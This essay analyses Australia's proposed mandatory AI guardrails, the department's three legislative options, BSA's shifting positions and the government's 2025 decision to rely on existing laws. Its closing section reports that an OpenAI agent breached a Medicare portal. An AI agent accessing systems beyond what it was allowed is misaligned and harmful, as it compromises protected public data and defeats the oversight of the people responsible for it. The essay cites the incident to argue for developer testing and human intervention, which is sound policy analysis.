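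Small customers complicate both BSA's and the department's approaches. A large bank can employ specialists to read a vendor's documentation and monitor its system, but a small credit union may have nobody who can do either. The department suggested that small and medium-sized businesses might keep less detailed records, and asked for other ideas. Less detailed records would save the credit union some time but wouldn't give it any expertise. The vendor has that expertise, so requiring it to supply monitoring tools and plain instructions with the product would be more efficient.

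The same ten guardrails would apply to the credit union and to a laboratory training one of the world's most powerful models. *Mandatory Guardrails*, a summary of another group's submission, notes that the department's paper recognised the risks of weaponisation and loss of control over advanced AI. No single set of duties could be strict enough for those risks and still manageable for a small lender. The department said the guardrails should be tailored to a system's risks, but it left most of that tailoring for later, apart from the extra duties on makers of general-purpose models.

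CHOICE also wanted explicit guidelines on when to suspend or terminate a system, because a company might otherwise keep adding safeguards to a system it should switch off. The guidelines would have to cover both developers and deployers. The bank is likely to notice first that its applicants are being treated unfairly, but it can stop only its own use of the system, while the vendor can withdraw it from every lender.

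## Choosing the kind of law, and what the government decided

These duties would not bind anyone until Parliament put them into law. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources offered three ways to do this. Parliament could amend existing laws one sector at a time (Option 1), pass a framework law that existing laws would then adopt (Option 2), or pass an AI Act for the whole economy (Option 3).

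| | Option 1: existing laws | Option 2: framework law | Option 3: AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | Each agency, for its own laws | Parliament sets common definitions and guardrails, and agencies amend their own laws to apply them | Parliament, in one Act |
| Who enforces them | Existing regulators | Existing regulators, using existing penalties | An AI regulator, alongside existing regulators |
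| Do they reach developers? | Only where existing law allows | Only where existing law allows | Yes, directly |
| Main weakness | Gaps and inconsistent rules | Consistent definitions but many of the same gaps | Possible duplication of existing law |

### Amending existing laws

Under Option 1, each agency would review its laws and add any missing guardrails. Regulators could then issue guidance for the businesses they supervise. Those businesses already know the laws, and a company in a single sector would face little duplication. The government could also learn from the first amendments before making more.

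The department gave an example where this had more or less worked. Under the Online Safety Act 2021, industry bodies write codes on illegal and restricted material, and the regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, can impose a standard if a code is inadequate. The commissioner asked for changes to the search engine code to take account of generative AI, and registered the new version in September 2023, which came into force in March 2024. In June 2024 the commissioner registered a standard with duties for platforms that distribute open-source models and for the riskiest consumer-facing generative AI services.

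So an existing regulator can act quickly, and can regulate companies further up the supply chain than a model's final user. But the commissioner already had power over a wide range of internet services, and the AI measures cover only the most harmful material, such as terrorist content and child sexual abuse. Many other Australian laws place duties on businesses that use AI rather than those that develop it.

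Most of the guardrails are preventive, but the department said that Option 1 could introduce duties before sale only where existing law already allowed them, as the law on therapeutic goods does. This limit is partly a matter of definition. Parliament can give any regulator new powers, but the department treated such changes as further reform that might have to accompany Option 1.

Option 1 also had practical problems. Agencies might define high-risk AI differently, and a regulator with little money or technical expertise might give AI low priority. Businesses could face several consultations at once. The department thought Option 1 would need strong central coordination and a clear statement of what the government expected from regulators. It also suggested using the government's existing guides to drafting laws and framing offences to keep the wording consistent.

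Britain had taken a similar approach in March 2023, when it gave its existing regulators five principles to apply to AI. Within a year, the same government was considering binding requirements for developers of highly capable general-purpose models. The next government announced in July 2024 that it would seek to legislate for the most powerful models. Britain's experience suggests that leaving most uses of AI to sector regulators can leave nobody responsible for the models themselves.

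### A framework law

Option 2 would put the definition of high-risk AI and the guardrails in one new law, but they would have no force until another law referred to them. Australia's existing Regulatory Powers (Standard Provisions) Act 2014 works in roughly this way. It contains standard monitoring, investigation and enforcement powers for regulators to use under other legislation.

The department expected agencies to adopt the common provisions unless they had compelling policy reasons not to. An agency could amend an Act or regulations to refer to the framework. A regulator could also refer to it in non-binding guidance.

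Under Option 1, the agency responsible for credit law could impose guardrails on the bank that uses the vendor's loan-assessment system, while another agency wrote different rules for employers that used the vendor's recruitment software. Under Option 2, both products would face the same definition of high risk once the relevant laws adopted it, which would benefit the vendor. But the AI laboratory behind the loan-assessment system is neither a lender nor an employer, so it might fall outside both laws.

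The department is slightly inconsistent about this option. It lists filling gaps between regulatory regimes as a benefit, then says the option "retains gaps across regimes" because it depends on the scope and powers of existing laws. The second statement is more convincing, because a common definition makes gaps easier to see but somebody still has to amend a law to close them. The department also warned that agencies would need to coordinate their reforms, so coverage would take time.

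### A single AI Act

Option 3 would impose the guardrails directly. The bank, the vendor and the laboratory would all have duties under the same Act, and an independent AI regulator would enforce them where existing regulators did not. The regulator could be a new body or an existing one with wider powers. The department saw advantages in consistent enforcement and in building expertise in one place for other regulators to use.

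An obvious objection to an AI Act is that it would duplicate existing rules, since banks already answer to financial regulators and medical device manufacturers already need approval for their products. To address this, the department proposed making the Act a baseline. A sector's own law would take precedence where it met or exceeded the Act's standards, and agencies and regulators could agree on exemptions. The department modelled this on Canada's draft Act, which left AI in medical devices to existing legislation.

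This is a sensible design, but the exemptions would be difficult to write. Someone would have to decide, for example, whether a financial regulator's rules on risk management were equivalent to guardrail 2. If the regulator's rules were equivalent to only some of the guardrails, a bank might need to follow both laws. The department acknowledged that Option 3 could add complexity, and that setting up a regulator would take time and money.

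### Could existing regulators do the job?

Several respondents wanted the single Act. The Australian Academy of Science's *Submission—AI guardrails in high-risk settings* (2024) recommended Option 3. CHOICE called for an AI Act, and Per Capita wanted one enforced by an AI Commissioner. ACCAN, which represents consumers of communications services, supported a mandatory whole-of-economy approach that would apply before harm occurred and give government and business a default baseline.

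Financial firms were more inclined to rely on existing laws. AFMA, a financial markets industry association, said that existing rules, modified where necessary, should be the primary restraint on AI in those markets. It accepted that assessments like those in the guardrails could be appropriate when AI was the principal basis for a consequential decision and existing constraints were insufficient. FinTech Australia wanted the guardrails to fill gaps in existing laws without duplicating them. It also wanted a technology-neutral approach, in which rules apply to an activity whether or not it involves AI.

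These groups disagreed more about what should happen where sector laws did not apply than about whether those laws were useful. Under Option 1, the guardrails would not cover a risky use of AI until an agency noticed it and amended the right law. Under Option 3, the guardrails would apply unless someone had agreed an exemption. The choice therefore depends on how well existing regulators can find and close gaps in the law.

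AFMA's position is reasonable for financial markets, which regulators watch closely. The department said that finance already had many obligations supporting responsible AI use. This does not show that existing law is enough for recruitment software, which no regulator supervises as closely, or for a general-purpose model that a developer sells into every sector. The case for a single Act is strongest for general-purpose models.

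Part of the technology industry supported new rules. In a media release welcoming the proposals, AIIA (2024) urged the government to adopt the guardrails "swiftly", with the aim of having them in place before the next election. It argued that they would give businesses and consumers confidence in AI. The government had not put the guardrails into law by the election in May 2025.

### BSA and the call for a pause

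BSA's public page for its October 2024 submission does not include a preferred option or a view on regulators or timing. BSA stated its position on Australian AI legislation most clearly in September 2025, after the Productivity Commission had recommended pausing the guardrails.

The Commission had taken part in the 2024 consultation. The Productivity Commission's *Regulating AI in high-risk settings* (2024) dealt with the definition of high-risk AI and the three options. In August 2025 the Commission returned to the subject in an interim report on data and digital technology. As BSA summarised it, the report recommended that the government:

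- carry out "gap analyses" to find out which AI risks existing laws could handle;
- pause work on economy-wide AI rules, including the guardrails, until it had finished;
- regulate AI specifically only as a last resort, where it could neither adapt existing frameworks sufficiently nor write workable technology-neutral rules.

BSA agreed with all of this. The Commission's reason for the pause was to avoid duplicating existing regulation and imposing unnecessary compliance costs. BSA added that the government could save time by drawing on its 2022 consultation, although that consultation predated the generative AI boom.

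A government should know what its laws cover before it adds to them, so the proposal sounds sensible, but the department thought it had already answered the main question. It said in 2024 that its consultations had shown the regulatory system was "not fit for purpose" to deal with AI's distinct risks. It also had reviews of healthcare, consumer and copyright law under way, with A$4.2 million to clarify and strengthen existing laws. On 15 October 2024, eleven days after submissions on the guardrails were due, officials opened a consultation for the Australian Treasury's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2025).

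The Commission was asking for something more comprehensive. That could be worthwhile, but reviewing laws one at a time is a poor way to find risks that no single law covers. A review of consumer law can establish whether a buyer has a remedy for a faulty AI product, but it is less likely to establish who should test a general-purpose model before thousands of companies build on it. BSA wanted the gap analyses to focus on identifying high-risk *uses*, which would make them more likely to miss that question.

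Duties on the developers of such models might pass the Commission's last-resort test. Existing laws mostly regulate particular activities, so agencies would struggle to adapt them to a model with no single use. A technology-neutral duty to test all general-purpose software would be far too broad. A proper gap analysis could therefore lead to a narrow AI law for developers, even if it showed that banks and hospitals needed no new rules.

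### A coordinator without regulatory powers

BSA also asked the Productivity Commission to recommend a central body for AI policy. It said that sector regulators would remain best placed to handle risks in their own fields, but that responsibilities could become fragmented. The interim report had listed health, consumer protection, criminal law, defence, financial regulation, media and intellectual property among the areas affected by AI risks.

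BSA's proposed body would set overall policy, work with agencies to coordinate their approaches and keep the rules proportionate to risk. It would not be a regulator or draft regulations for others.

Together with the pause, this is closest to Option 1, and BSA's coordinator would do much of the work that the department had said Option 1 needed. But Option 1 would still have written the guardrails into sector laws that lacked them, whereas BSA endorsed the view that guardrails were appropriate only if existing or technology-neutral rules could not adequately reduce the risk.

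A coordinator could help a company that sells the same software to banks, hospitals and government agencies, for example by persuading regulators to use the same definition of high-risk AI. But it could not make a reluctant regulator spend money on AI, or give one a power that its legislation lacked. Per Capita's commissioner would have had an Act to enforce. BSA's coordinating body may be enough to address duplication, but not a situation where nobody has authority over a developer.

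### BSA's earlier calls for legislation

Two years before it supported the pause, BSA told a US Senate committee that best-practice documents, including its own, were "not enough, and legislation is needed". It said new guardrails would build trust in AI and benefit the American economy. The Australian department made a similar argument a year later. Goodloe (2023) told a House committee in December 2023 that the president's executive order on AI did not replace the need for Congress to act, and that BSA had called for legislation to put guardrails on companies that develop and use high-risk AI.

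BSA can fairly reply that it had never asked for anything like the Australian proposals. It wanted Congress to require companies to identify and mitigate the risks of high-risk AI, preferably through impact assessments, while Australia was considering ten duties and a certificate of compliance. A pause is also not a permanent refusal, and Australia may have had more suitable law in place than the United States did.

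Still, BSA's position changed, at least in emphasis. In May 2024 it had supported "legislative requirements" for impact assessments, without making them depend on a review of existing laws. In September 2025 it made four recommendations on AI to the Productivity Commission, covering high-risk uses, roles in the supply chain, the coordinating body and copyright. None asked for mandatory impact assessments, though BSA could have recommended this one duty while the other guardrails were on hold.

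BSA's support for a pause is therefore hard to reconcile with what it told the Senate in 2023 and Australian parliamentarians in May 2024. It is unclear whether it also conflicts with BSA's October 2024 submission to the department.

BSA has continued to support legislation in other countries. In July 2026 it urged a US Senate committee to adopt a federal AI framework with a single national standard that would override differing state laws. The framework would include narrowly tailored safeguards for frontier (most advanced) models that pose national security risks. The same month, BSA responded to Malaysia's consultation on a planned AI Governance Bill by suggesting refinements to the bill's approach.

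A likely explanation is that BSA compares a proposed law with what its members would otherwise face. A federal law in the United States could spare them dozens of state laws, and in Malaysia the government was already preparing a bill. In Australia, the alternative to the guardrails was existing law, which BSA's members already had to follow. This is an inference from the pattern, and BSA may sincerely think that Australia's existing laws are better suited to AI. But the pattern makes it hard to read BSA's support for the pause as a general objection to AI legislation.

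International alignment is an argument both for a single Act and for waiting. BSA wants countries to make their rules interoperable, and the department thought a single Act would fit best with the EU and Canada. But the Canadian bill lapsed in January 2025, and the EU later postponed its duties for listed high-risk uses. By waiting, Australia avoided copying rules that might change, but it also gave up the chance to influence them by example.

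### The government's decision

In December 2025 the government published a National AI Plan that relied mainly on existing laws and regulators, and it said it would not proceed with the mandatory guardrails for now. The Productivity Commission completed its final report the same month.

The outcome suited BSA, but there is no evidence that BSA caused it. The Commission had recommended the pause before BSA endorsed it, and financial industry groups had argued in 2024 for relying on existing laws.

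The government's decision also fell short of Option 1, which would have required agencies to look for missing guardrails and add them. The decision left the ten guardrails without legal force in any sector, though companies could still follow the Voluntary AI Safety Standard. The department had expected regulators to keep changing the rules for their own sectors if the government did nothing more, but warned that this could leave gaps and inconsistencies.

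The issue came up again in 2026, after an OpenAI agent breached a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In November, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* that the government was planning a tougher response.

An incident like this is hard to address sector by sector. Health and privacy laws can require an agency to protect its portal, but the agent's developer is not a healthcare provider. Under Option 3, a regulator could have required the developer to test the agent and make sure that people could intervene. Even that might not have been enough, because the developer would not have needed its first conformity assessment until it was about to put the system on the market, which is too late to prevent harm during internal testing.
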